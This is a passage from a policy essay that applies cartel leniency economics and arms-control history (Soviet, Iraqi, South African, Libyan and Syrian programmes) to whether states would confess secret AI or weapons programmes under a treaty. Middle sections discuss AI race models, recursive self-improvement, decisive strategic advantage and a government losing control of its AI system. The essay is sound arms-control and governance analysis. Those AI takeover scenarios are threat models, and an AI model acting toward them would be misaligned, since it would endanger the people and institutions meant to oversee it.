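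Bigoni and co-authors (2012) used two sellers with similar but not identical products and a 10 per cent chance of detection. Leniency again reduced prices and the number of cartels, and more of the cartels were discovered. When the researchers also used one seller's fine to reward the other for reporting, prices fell to about the competitive level.

The same team later reduced the authority's chance of detecting a cartel to 2 per cent and then to zero. Leniency still led to fewer cartels, even at zero, when a seller who kept quiet could be caught only if the other seller confessed. This is the clearest evidence that a partner can take the place of an inspector, at least when the authority can impose the fine once somebody confesses.

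Other experiments were less favourable to leniency. Cartels that survive its introduction may become more resilient, probably because the least trusting members have already left. Leniency also worked less well when sellers could write freely to each other than when they could only propose prices. Executives in a real cartel can meet in person and may have known one another for years, so laboratory results could overstate how easily leniency divides them.

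### Firms that disclose without a partner

A company that pollutes a river usually acts alone, so it resembles a state with a secret programme more closely than a cartel member does. In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) studied disclosures under the US Environmental Protection Agency's self-reporting policy, the Audit Policy. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if the agency had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them. They were also more likely to disclose violations if they had immunity from prosecution for them.

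Another study, however, found no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased disclosure. It compared 551 companies that had used the policy between 1998 and 2000 with 551 that had broken environmental law but had not used the policy. The agency had caught every company in the second group, so these companies had probably received more inspections than most, which would make any effect of inspections on the first group harder to see. Short and Toffel's result is therefore more convincing, although inspectors may also have visited facilities they already suspected.

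Even if inspections do bring disclosures, most may be as minor as those described in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*.

### Why firms applied less often

Leniency applications in OECD member countries fell by 58 per cent between 2015 and 2021, according to the OECD's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023). They then recovered, and OECD (2025) counted 383 applications in 2023 across a wider set of countries, the most since 2016. Applications fell by 20 per cent in 2024. The OECD's published annual changes, which exclude the United States, imply that the 2024 total was more than a third below the 2015 total.

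Lawsuits are a common explanation for the fall in leniency applications. Immunity spares a firm the fine but usually not the claims of its customers, who can sue more easily once the firm has admitted to the cartel. A 2014 EU directive helps victims claim compensation, and PYMNTS, a business news outlet, reports that applications fell faster in several countries that had recently made such claims easier. But applications also fell sharply in the United States, where customers have been able to sue for generations. Since 2004, a successful applicant there has owed only the actual damages, instead of three times as much, if it helps the victims.

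The spread of leniency programmes has complicated confession. Of the 66 jurisdictions in the OECD's survey, 61 now have one. Immunity in one country doesn't bind the authorities in another, so a member of an international cartel may have to apply in a dozen places within days. If another member applies first in one of those places, the firm will have supplied evidence against itself and will still face a fine there.

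Weaker detection may have mattered more. In 2020, when the pandemic kept investigators at home, the number of dawn raids on suspected cartels fell by 64 per cent and leniency applications fell by 46 per cent. Firms had other worries that year, so the fall in raids may not explain the whole drop in applications, but a firm had less reason to confess when nobody was likely to search its offices. The OECD also suggests that some authorities came to rely on leniency and moved staff away from finding cartels by other means. If so, they reduced the risk of detection that had persuaded firms to apply.

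A more encouraging possibility is that leniency and heavy fines worked and fewer firms now form cartels. Applications would fall in either case, so their number does not show which explanation is correct.

Confessions still start a large share of cartel cases in some places. JD Supra reports that all three British cartel cases in 2025 began with a leniency application, as did two of the European Commission's three. The share is much smaller across competition cases of all kinds, which include cases against single dominant firms that have no partner to report them. According to the *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026), leniency applicants started 11 per cent of enforcement actions in 2025 and whistleblowers 3 per cent. Complaints led to 32 per cent and the authorities' own initiative to 25 per cent, while the origin of the rest was unknown.

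Recent reforms are meant to make silence riskier again. In July 2025 the US Justice Department began offering rewards to individuals who report cartels and other antitrust crimes that affect the Postal Service. A person whose information leads to a criminal fine of at least $1 million can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the fine. The department announced the first award, of $1 million, in January 2026. An accountant who noticed the cartel but took no part in it does not need immunity, but a reward may compensate her for losing her job. In a 2025 report on its cartel recommendation, the OECD likewise pairs leniency with active detection, such as searching public procurement data for suspicious bids.

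### What carries over to treaties

A state that runs a secret programme alone has no partner that might confess first. In the two-firm example, it would always face the column in which the other firm stays silent. It would expect to lose 28 by saying nothing and 40 by confessing, even with full immunity, so it would say nothing. The treaty body could change this by raising the chance of detection, increasing the penalty or paying for the confession, but it could not rely on a race to confess.

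Immunity also weakens deterrence more when there is only one violator. An authority that forgives one member of a four-firm cartel can still fine the other three, and none of the four can be sure beforehand that it will be the one forgiven. If a treaty body offers immunity to a state that acts alone, the state can count on receiving it, and the treaty body has no one else to penalise.

Some treaty violations involve partners. Iraq bought nuclear technology from companies in several countries, and any of those companies could have reported the others. Two governments that develop a forbidden weapon together would be in much the same position as two firms in a cartel. A treaty could offer immunity to the first to disclose the project, if the other parties to the treaty could and would penalise the second. Allies may be harder to divide than competitors, though, because each depends on the other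 for its security as well as for the project.

The people who work on a secret programme are a more widely available substitute for a partner. Even a government acting alone needs scientists, builders and officials, and the American policies for individuals show how an authority can deal with such people separately from their employer. A treaty could offer them, or the staff of an AI company, money, immunity and a safe place to live. But while a firm can do little more than dismiss a sales manager who reports it, a government can tap its scientists' telephones, take away their passports and arrest their families.

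## When the hidden activity is worth more than the penalty

A government that taps its scientists' telephones to keep a programme secret presumably values the programme highly. That value, V, can matter more than the penalty when the government decides whether to disclose. V could be enormous for a technology that might let one country dominate the others.

### Adding the value of the programme

The condition that Motta and Polo's model implies for a cartel member also fits a state that runs a forbidden programme alone. Silence is worth (1 − p)V − ps to the state on average and confessing is worth −r, so it confesses if and only if

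r ≤ ps − (1 − p)V

This use of the condition for treaties is only an illustration. Nobody has measured V for a real programme, and the calculation leaves out the private cost of reporting, k.

Suppose again that p is 0.3 and s is 100, so the expected penalty for silence is 30. If the programme is worth 20, a silent state keeps 14 on average, and it will confess if the penalty for confessing is no more than 16. If the programme is worth 60, a silent state keeps 42 on average, which is more than the expected penalty. Forgiveness is then not enough to make the state confess, and the treaty body would have to pay it at least 12 to do so.

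An amnesty sets r at zero, so it produces a confession only if

p ≥ V/(V + s)

A non-punitive treaty sets s at zero as well. The condition then becomes 0 ≤ −(1 − p)V, which holds for a programme with positive value only if detection is certain. If detection is uncertain, the state needs aid of at least (1 − p)V to have a reason to disclose.

| Value of the programme (V) | Highest r that produces a confession, if p = 0.3 | Chance of detection at which an amnesty is enough | Aid needed without penalties, if p = 0.3 |
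|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.17 | 14 |
| 60 | −12 (a payment) | 0.38 | 42 |
| 1,000 | −670 (a payment) | 0.91 | 700 |

When the programme is worth 1,000, an amnesty works only if the chance of detection is at least about 91 per cent. Leniency also loses most of its advantage over a non-punitive rule, because a payment of 670 is about as hard to arrange as one of 700. A penalty of 100 matters little to a state that would lose so much by confessing. If the other parties could impose a penalty of 1,000, an amnesty would need only a 50 per cent chance of detection.

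Large payments also have a worse drawback than ordinary aid, because a state that expected 670 for abandoning a secret programme could start one to collect the payment.

### Detection has to come before success

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination" (quoted in Sytsma, 2026, *Decisive Economic Advantage*). Rivals could no longer punish the holder of such a lead. A smaller lead would be enough to defeat a treaty, since its holder would only have to be strong enough to ignore the penalty.

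An authority can fine a cartel years after it has made its money, but discovering a secret programme does the other parties no good if the programme has already given a state a decisive advantage. Only detection early enough for them to stop the programme should count towards p.

Suppose inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of finding a programme in any one year. If the programme takes ten years, they have about a 65 per cent chance of finding it in time. If it takes two years, the chance is 19 per cent. To reach the 91 per cent needed in the example for a two-year programme, inspectors would need about a 70 per cent chance each year. Faster research therefore weakens a treaty even if the inspectors are as good as before.

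The other parties can't make up for poor detection by threatening a heavier penalty later, as a domestic regulator sometimes can, because a state that expects to dominate them will discount the threat. How much it does so depends on how complete its advantage would be, since a rival whose nuclear weapons could survive an attack might still be able to punish it.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) present a formal model in which one state can secretly invest in weapons, with a small chance of succeeding in each period. Until it succeeds, the other state may detect the investment and respond, for example with sanctions, an arms build-up of its own or an invasion. Once it has the weapons, the first state can demand a more generous settlement of the two states' disputes.

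In the simplest version of the agreement, the second state rewards the first for not arming and withdraws the reward if it learns of any cheating. The reward has to outweigh the temptation to cheat. In an invented example that ignores the discounting of later gains, new weapons would be worth 1,000 to the first state. One period of investment costs 10 and has a 5 per cent chance of success, so the expected gain from cheating is 50 minus 10, or 40.

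If the second state detects 30 per cent of unsuccessful attempts, cheating has a 33.5 per cent chance of ending the reward, because successful attempts also become known. The reward then has to be worth about 119. If the state detects only 5 per cent of unsuccessful attempts, the reward has to be worth about 410. The second state cannot offer more than the agreement saves both sides in arms and conflict, so no agreement is possible if that saving is less than the required reward.

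Coe and Vaynman assume that each period is short and has a small chance of success, so that the second state has time to react. That assumption might not hold for secret AI research if progress suddenly accelerated. With the same payoffs and a 50 per cent chance of success in one period, the reward would have to be worth about 750 even if the second state detected 30 per cent of unsuccessful attempts.

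### What a confession tells rivals

Coe and Vaynman's main contribution concerns the information that monitoring reveals. An arms control agreement has to make a state's conduct visible enough for the other side to detect cheating, but it must also keep the state secure by not revealing so much that the other side gains a large military advantage. Coe and Vaynman call this conflict the transparency–security trade-off.

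An inspector who confirms that a base contains no forbidden missiles also learns how to attack the base. Inspection teams may include spies who recruit sources or help organise a coup. Coe and Vaynman note that voluntary reports carry a similar risk, because readers may infer things the state did not mean to disclose. If the trade-off is severe, no level of openness satisfies both requirements, and the two states cannot reach an agreement that would benefit both. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results still hold when both sides can arm.

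The same trade-off gives a government more to lose by confessing. Suppose it admits that it has trained a forbidden AI system. Saying where would identify the buildings and power lines that an enemy would have to destroy, and explaining how might save a rival months of failed experiments. If the government withholds both, the other parties cannot check that the system is gone, and they have little reason to believe a government that has already deceived them.

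Civilian uses make the problem harder. As Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), almost all technology has both military and civilian uses, and states do not want arms control to limit the valuable civilian ones. A government that opened an AI laboratory to inspectors could expose commercial secrets along with military ones. It might also have to close a project its companies relied on, which would increase V.

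Coe and Vaynman argue that the trade-off undermined efforts to limit Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, great-power arms competition in the 1920s and 1930s, and the Cold War arms race. They calculate that these contests account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help, but the superpowers accepted inspections in the rare cases where they judged the trade-off mild.

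This strongly supports the claim that states fear what disclosure reveals. But a government that is hiding a violation can cite the same fear, just as one that breaches a treaty deliberately can claim it was unable to comply. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether it is protecting its defences or its forbidden programme.

### Promises that no court can enforce

In the United States, a company can ask a judge to hold prosecutors to a leniency agreement. The Justice Department withdrew leniency from the shipping company Stolt-Nielsen in 2004 and charged it in 2006. A federal judge dismissed the charges in 2007 because he found that the company had kept its side of the agreement.

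A state that confesses to its rivals has no comparable protection. International courts generally need a state's consent to hear a case against it, and they have no police to enforce their judgments. Once the rivals have the confession, they no longer need to keep the promise that produced it. Coe and Vaynman describe the same danger in arms control, where information from monitoring can shift the balance of power so far that the monitoring state breaks the agreement to exploit its advantage.

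Even a small risk of betrayal can stop a confession. In the earlier example with a programme worth 20, a state could expect to lose 16 by staying silent. Suppose the other parties promise an amnesty but might still impose the full penalty of 100. The state will confess only if it thinks they are at least 84 per cent likely to keep their promise. With a programme worth 40, the state expects to lose only 2 by staying silent, so that likelihood must be at least 98 per cent.

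The promise becomes less reliable as the number of rivals grows. If each of five governments has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its word, and they decide independently, the chance that all five do so is about 77 per cent. Some may also change leaders before the programme is dismantled.

Governments sometimes keep promises that nobody can enforce because they want others to believe them later. That motive is probably strong in a treaty that handles minor shortfalls every year. It is weaker when a rival believes that one attack could end a threat to its survival, since it may not expect to need future disclosures from anyone.

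### What race models say about information

If a confession makes rivals hurry, it also affects everyone else. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is also the probability that its system works as intended. If the system fails, it causes a disaster equally bad for every team.

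The teams also want different things, which the model measures as enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Teams with more enmity take more risks to avoid losing.

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the probability of a disaster when no team knows any team's capability, when each team knows only its own, and when every team knows everyone's. The table applies their formulas to three cases. The capability range is how much skill can vary between teams, on a scale where abandoning all precautions adds 1 to a team's score.

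| Teams | Enmity | Capability range | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everybody knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When a team reveals its capability, the race moves from one where each team knows only its own capability towards one where every team knows everyone's. This makes a disaster more likely if the two teams are bitter enemies, but less likely if they are less hostile. The risk is lowest when teams don't know even their own capability, but a team that already knows cannot go back to not knowing.

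When everyone knows everyone else's capability, the leader takes just enough care to keep the runner-up from trying to overtake it. At full enmity, its level of care equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.8 ahead can therefore be fairly careful, while one that is 0.1 ahead takes almost no precautions. In this model, a confession is most dangerous when it reveals that the race is close.

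In that model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study races that vary in decisiveness, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Their conclusion about information is more balanced than that of Armstrong and colleagues, because states that learn about one another's capabilities may find they are far apart and compete less, or find they are close and compete harder.

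The response also depends on the laggard. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile to the leader, will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Confessing to a rival that is far behind or fairly friendly should therefore be less likely to provoke it into deploying something unsafe.

We can't infer from these results whether a state would choose to confess. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams know that they are in a race and what each of them wants. What they know about capabilities is set from outside the model, and no team has a forbidden project to hide or a treaty penalty to fear. If the existence of the race were secret, a confession could also prompt other states to start racing.

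### How long an AI lead might last

So far the example has treated the prize as certain. If a government thought its programme had only a 2 per cent chance of producing an advantage worth 1,000, V would be 20, and the government would confess in return for a reduced penalty of 16. A lead that rivals could erase within months would also be worth less. The case for confession is therefore much stronger if decisive AI advantages are unlikely or short-lived.

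The best available measurements compare closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

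Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for cyber capabilities, which matter more for military power than general test scores do. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, says the overall gap on Epoch's index has been roughly three to seven months since the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025. It cautions that the scores give only a partial measure of capability because standard tests run models with simpler software than the tools developers trained them to use.

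A lead of a few months between published models has not allowed any developer to dominate the rest, but a secret lead may last longer. Rivals can study a published model's answers and train their own systems on them, which they can't do with a model that is never released. A developer's unreleased models may also be well ahead of its latest product. Researchers who change jobs and hackers who steal files would shorten a secret lead, though nobody has good data on how much.

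A short lead could also grow if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, a process that many researchers call recursive self-improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this would become self-sustaining, so that progress kept accelerating without more researchers or computer chips. They multiply three quantities:

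- how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve

Progress accelerates by itself if the product of three responses is greater than 1: the response of algorithms to research effort, of capability to better algorithms, and of research productivity to capability. Existing estimates put the first at about 1 and the second at about 6.5, so each extra point on Epoch's index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

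The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's engineers reported in a company survey that Claude models made them about four times as productive. That comes to 9 per cent for each of the 16 points that Claude models had gained on Epoch's index since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the benefit, so the true figure may be lower still. They also think the figure is rising, and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They warn that such acceleration could turn relatively small differences in technical skill between developers or states into large differences in power.

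They describe several bottlenecks that might prevent this. Some research suggests that better algorithms help most when developers also have more computing power. That would slow a secret programme and make it easier to detect, because large data centres are hard to hide. If better algorithms were enough by themselves, a state could make dangerous progress in buildings that inspectors already knew about and thought harmless.

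Sytsma's report for RAND, an American research organisation, examines what happens to an early lead in artificial general intelligence, which he models as AI that can fully replace human workers. He ran 4,000 simulations of two competing economies, in which the leader had an initial advantage of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The lead faded in about a fifth of the runs, whatever its initial length. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62 per cent of runs, depending on the length of the lead and the speed of investment.

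Almost all of these extreme outcomes involved AI that sped up its own improvement. In such cases, if the follower waited until the leader was five times richer, even a strong package of restrictions on the leader's chips, supply chains and infrastructure prevented the hundredfold gap only 12 per cent of the time. Rivals may therefore lose their chance to stop a programme well before anyone would call its owner dominant.

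Sytsma chose wide ranges for quantities that nobody can yet measure and treated every value in a range as equally likely, so the percentages partly reflect those choices and are not forecasts. He also assumes that the AI works reliably and stays under control. Even with self-improving AI, the hundredfold gap took about ten years to develop on average, and a poorer rival with nuclear weapons would still be dangerous in the meantime.

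The evidence suggests that a four-month lead today is worth far less than world domination, but it does not put a reliable limit on V. A government's own estimate of V also determines whether it confesses. Leaders who believe that the first country to build a powerful AI will rule the others have a reason to hide their programme even if they are wrong.

### Reasons to disclose anyway

A state may benefit from disclosing if its rivals already suspect it of arming secretly. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that fears a rival's secret arming may build up its own weapons or attack before the rival succeeds. If a confession would calm that fear, a state that stays silent risks an arms race or attack it could have avoided. An amnesty would work without any payment if the expected loss from that risk were at least 12 for the programme worth 60, or at least 670 for the programme worth 1,000.

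Reassurance works best for a state that has less to hide than its rivals imagine. If rivals believe the state is six months from a decisive advantage and it can show that it is ten years away, they have less reason to hurry. A state that really is six months away would confirm its rivals' fears by disclosing this, and would tell them how long they have left to attack. The states closest to a decisive advantage therefore have the least to gain from disclosing, even though their disclosure matters most.

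A leader might also get something in return for openness. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. A laggard that had been secretly pursuing that technology could value those discoveries more than any cash payment a treaty body could afford. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large.

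Fear of the technology can also lower V. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control of AI systems. Suppose a government values success at 1,000 but sees a 40 per cent chance of losing control of the system and suffering a loss of 1,000. The programme is then worth 200 on average. With a penalty of 100, an amnesty would be enough if the chance of detection were at least 67 per cent, compared with 91 per cent without that fear.

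But a government that fears its own system can switch it off without telling anyone. It has reason to disclose the problem when it needs something from others, such as technical help to contain the system, or when it wants to warn rivals who are about to make the same mistake. Governments, like pilots, share an interest in avoiding some kinds of accident. A warning could describe the failure but omit most of how the system was built, to limit what rivals could copy.

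Rivals might not believe such a warning, since a government in the lead could invent one to slow them down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams know that a disaster would hurt them as much as anyone, but they still cut precautions when they think a rival might win. Fear of losing control is therefore most likely to make a government disclose a problem if it expects its rivals to stop as well.

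## What states with secret weapons programmes disclosed

Nobody can put a figure on V for a real weapons programme, but we know roughly when several governments disclosed theirs, what had happened just before, and some of what they still left out. The cases below are the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa, Libya, Syria and South Korea.

### False declarations about Soviet biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors and sets no penalties. A party that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The treaty was therefore almost non-punitive for the Soviet government, although exposure would have damaged its relations with the West.

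The Soviet Union ratified the treaty in 1975 and secretly expanded its programme. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at institutes that claimed to develop drugs and vaccines. American intelligence had planted false information suggesting that the United States was cheating too. In testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials that this disinformation had not influenced the Soviet decision to violate the treaty.

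In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange yearly declarations as a confidence-building measure. Each government was to list its high-security biological laboratories and report unusual outbreaks of disease. Nobody checked the declarations, and for decades fewer than half the parties filed one. In its declarations, the Soviet Union listed some of its laboratories but admitted to no offensive work. At the 1986 conference its delegates blamed tainted meat for an anthrax outbreak that had killed at least 64 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, though the anthrax had leaked from a military laboratory. A paper in a newsletter from UNIDIR (1991), the UN's disarmament research institute, credited the Soviet Union and the United States with "leading constructive roles" at that conference, so a government can evidently help design a reporting system while lying to the other members.

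In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the secret institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. The British and American governments raised it privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, but his officials denied everything. When Western experts visited four sites in January 1991, the staff had removed evidence and rehearsed cover stories. By then the chance of detection, p, was close to 1, at least for London and Washington. But neither government wanted to weaken Gorbachev by accusing the Soviet Union publicly, so it could keep denying the programme without penalty.

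The parties expanded the declarations in 1991, in an annex to the BWC Third Review Conference's *Final Document* (1992). They added Form F, on which governments were to describe any offensive or defensive biological programme they had run since 1 January 1946. The Soviet Union broke up before the first of these forms was due. Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, admitted the Soviet programme to the American president early in 1992 and banned the work in April. The newspaper *Izvestiya* ran the headline "This Means Work Was Under Way And We Were Deceived", as listed in translation in CBW Events' *USSR and the Biological Weapons Convention*.

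Russia declared the offensive programme on its Form F in 1992. That September, a deputy foreign minister said publicly that banned activities had continued from 1946 until March 1992, according to The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban*. Form F asks only about activities since 1946, but the programme dated from 1928, according to a presentation from CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland. Russia's declaration answered the form's question but did not satisfy the British and American governments. Russia agreed to clarify the declaration in a joint statement reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists.

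Yeltsin had reasons to disclose the programme that Gorbachev lacked, since he could blame the Soviet system and wanted Western aid. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Russia also offered to open a laboratory in St Petersburg to British and American visitors at once, but the visitors asked for time to prepare. Russian officers never let the foreign experts into the main military laboratories, and the visits stopped in the mid-1990s. CISSM counts both Gorbachev and Yeltsin as having failed to end the programme, which suggests that a leader's wish to disclose is not enough if the generals who run the laboratories disagree. Russia now says it has no biological weapons, while the United States accuses it of still running an offensive programme.

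### Iraq's "full, final and complete" disclosures

Iraq faced much heavier penalties. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare and give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. An oil embargo would continue until Iraq complied, and it risked air strikes if it obstructed the inspectors. UNSCOM, a special UN commission, inspected the biological, chemical and missile programmes, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, inspected the nuclear programme.

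Iraq at first declared that it had no biological weapons, and then admitted only to some research. In autumn 1994 UNSCOM disproved this by comparing the equipment and growth media (nutrients for growing bacteria) that Iraq had bought with what it could account for. Iraq said the media were for hospitals, but it had bought far more than hospitals could use. The Iraq Inquiry, a British official investigation of the 2003 war, quotes UNSCOM's conclusion that the declarations were "fundamentally wrong and misleading".

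On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted to an offensive biological programme for the first time, but denied having put the agents into weapons. UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events* attributes the admission to its investigations and to "irrefutable evidence". That month Iraq also threatened to stop cooperating unless it saw progress towards lifting the sanctions by the end of August. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, also asked the head of UNSCOM, Rolf Ekéus, to offer the United States information about terrorist networks if it would ease its position on sanctions. The American national security advisor declined.

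On 8 August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then dropped its threat and admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. On 20 August officials took inspectors to a farm where they found crates of documents, and said that Kamel had hidden them there without the government's knowledge. Ekéus did not question Kamel until the evening of 22 August (UNSCOM, *Note for the File*, 1995). Iraq was apparently hurrying to disclose what it expected Kamel to reveal, as a cartel member does when it expects a partner to confess to the authorities.

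Iraq still withheld information. Its new information contradicted many of its earlier declarations, and UNSCOM had to revise some of its own assessments, according to a report to the Security Council (United Nations, 1995). One expert told PBS that the million pages Iraq handed over described all its biological work as research and contained nothing about weapons. By December Iraq had submitted another set of "full, final and complete" declarations, which the Iraq Inquiry says did not meet UNSCOM's requirements either.

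FAIR's *Star Witness on Iraq Said Weapons Were Destroyed* points out that Kamel told UNSCOM Iraq had destroyed all its weapons. He was probably right about most of them, since American inspectors who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found no stockpiles. Iraq had destroyed the weapons in 1991 with no inspectors present and few records. By the time it told the truth, it had given so many false accounts that nobody could safely believe it.

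Iraq also had little reason to expect forgiveness. American officials said more than once that sanctions should continue as long as Saddam stayed in power. If Iraq's leaders believed them, the penalty for confessing, r, was as large as the full penalty, s. When r = s, the earlier condition for confessing, r ≤ ps − (1 − p)V, holds only if detection is certain. That fits Iraq's behaviour in August 1995, when it disclosed mainly what it thought Kamel would tell the inspectors anyway.

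Iraq let inspectors in only because of the embargo and the threat of force, and without inspectors it would have had no reason to correct its first declaration. Supporters of non-punitive treaties could still reasonably argue that heavy penalties drove Iraq to conceal its weapons programmes, but the stronger criticism is that the Security Council never made it clear that the penalties would end if Iraq told the truth.

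Kamel's fate is relevant to any scheme that relies on insiders. He returned to Iraq in February 1996 after Saddam promised him a pardon, and gunmen from his own clan killed him within days. Pasechnik settled in England and lived there until he died in 2001.

### South Africa and Libya give up their programmes

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in the 1970s and 1980s, mainly because it feared Soviet-backed forces in southern Africa. It had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so building them did not violate the treaty. By 1989 Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and the new president, F. W. de Klerk, wanted to end his country's isolation. He ordered engineers to dismantle the bombs, and South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991 as the engineers were finishing.

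The treaty required South Africa to declare its nuclear material to the IAEA, but not to explain what it had used the material for. South Africa declared its enriched uranium and didn't mention the bombs. Inspectors found apparent gaps in the uranium accounts, and foreign governments and the press increasingly suspected a weapons programme. In March 1993 de Klerk told parliament about the bombs and invited the IAEA to inspect any site. The agency found no sign that South Africa had kept a bomb or hidden any uranium, and no penalty followed.

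The programme had lost its value to de Klerk's government well before he disclosed it. It may even have become a liability, because the white minority was about to give up power and some of its leaders did not want the African National Congress to inherit nuclear weapons. This is the clearest case of a fall in V, since engineers had taken the bombs apart about two years before the announcement. De Klerk's disclosure was still incomplete, because officials had already shredded most of the weapons records and his speech left out Project Coast, the government's chemical and biological weapons programme. Most South Africans learned about Project Coast from public hearings in 1998.

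Libya had belonged to the treaty since 1975, so it was hiding a breach. It had bought centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and a bomb design from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. It had also made mustard gas. In March 2003, as American and British forces prepared to invade Iraq, Libyan envoys told British intelligence that their leader, Muammar Gaddafi, was willing to discuss his weapons. The talks moved slowly until October, when Western governments diverted and searched a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Gaddafi's government announced on 19 December that it would give up the programmes.

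American officials credited the invasion of Iraq with Libya's decision to disclose. Others pointed out that Libyan negotiators had offered to discuss chemical weapons in secret talks as early as 1999, when Libya wanted to escape the sanctions that followed the bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. The seized ship must also have mattered, because Libya could no longer deny the nuclear purchases. Libya was also giving up less than it might seem, since many of the centrifuge parts were still in their boxes and it was years away from a bomb.

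The IAEA and the United States treated Libya leniently. In March 2004 the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Libya had broken its obligations, but it reported this to the Security Council for information only and praised Libya's cooperation. The United States lifted most of its sanctions on Libya that year.

In 2011 rebels overthrew Gaddafi with the help of NATO air strikes. The new authorities then declared a stock of mustard gas and artillery shells that he had concealed. North Korean officials have cited his fall as a reason to keep their own weapons. Western governments intervened because of his attacks on the rebels, not because of anything he had disclosed, but that may not reassure a government deciding whether to disarm.

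### Syria before and after Assad

In August 2013 Syrian forces killed about 1,400 people with the nerve agent sarin in Ghouta, outside Damascus. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the next month to ward off American airstrikes (Associated Press, *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). It then had to declare its entire chemical weapons programme to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention.

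Syria declared 26 sites and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and other countries removed and destroyed all of the declared chemicals. No facilitative procedure has produced a comparable result. But foreign intelligence services already knew about much of the stockpile, and President Bashar al-Assad kept back weapons that were harder to find.

Once the chemicals had left the country, the threat receded. Inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration, and the government obstructed them. It moved chlorine cylinders without permission and refused a visa to a member of the inspection team, according to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021). The United States bombed Syria in 2017 and 2018 in response to chemical attacks on civilians, not to the false declaration. Russia's veto protected Assad from UN sanctions. In 2021 OPCW members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's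 voting rights, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported, but this probably mattered little to Assad.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government promised to destroy whatever remained, but it told the OPCW that it did not know what its predecessor had not declared. The OPCW had information about more than 100 further sites. By November 2025 inspectors had visited 19 places, and the government had not yet provided most of the documents or access to former staff they had asked for, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2025).

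Syrian officials handed over boxes of documents in January and March 2026, and in May a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The May edition of OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) also mentions buried barrels that contained chemical warfare agents. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Discovered Undeclared Chemical Weapons, Including Type Used In Ghouta Massacre*.

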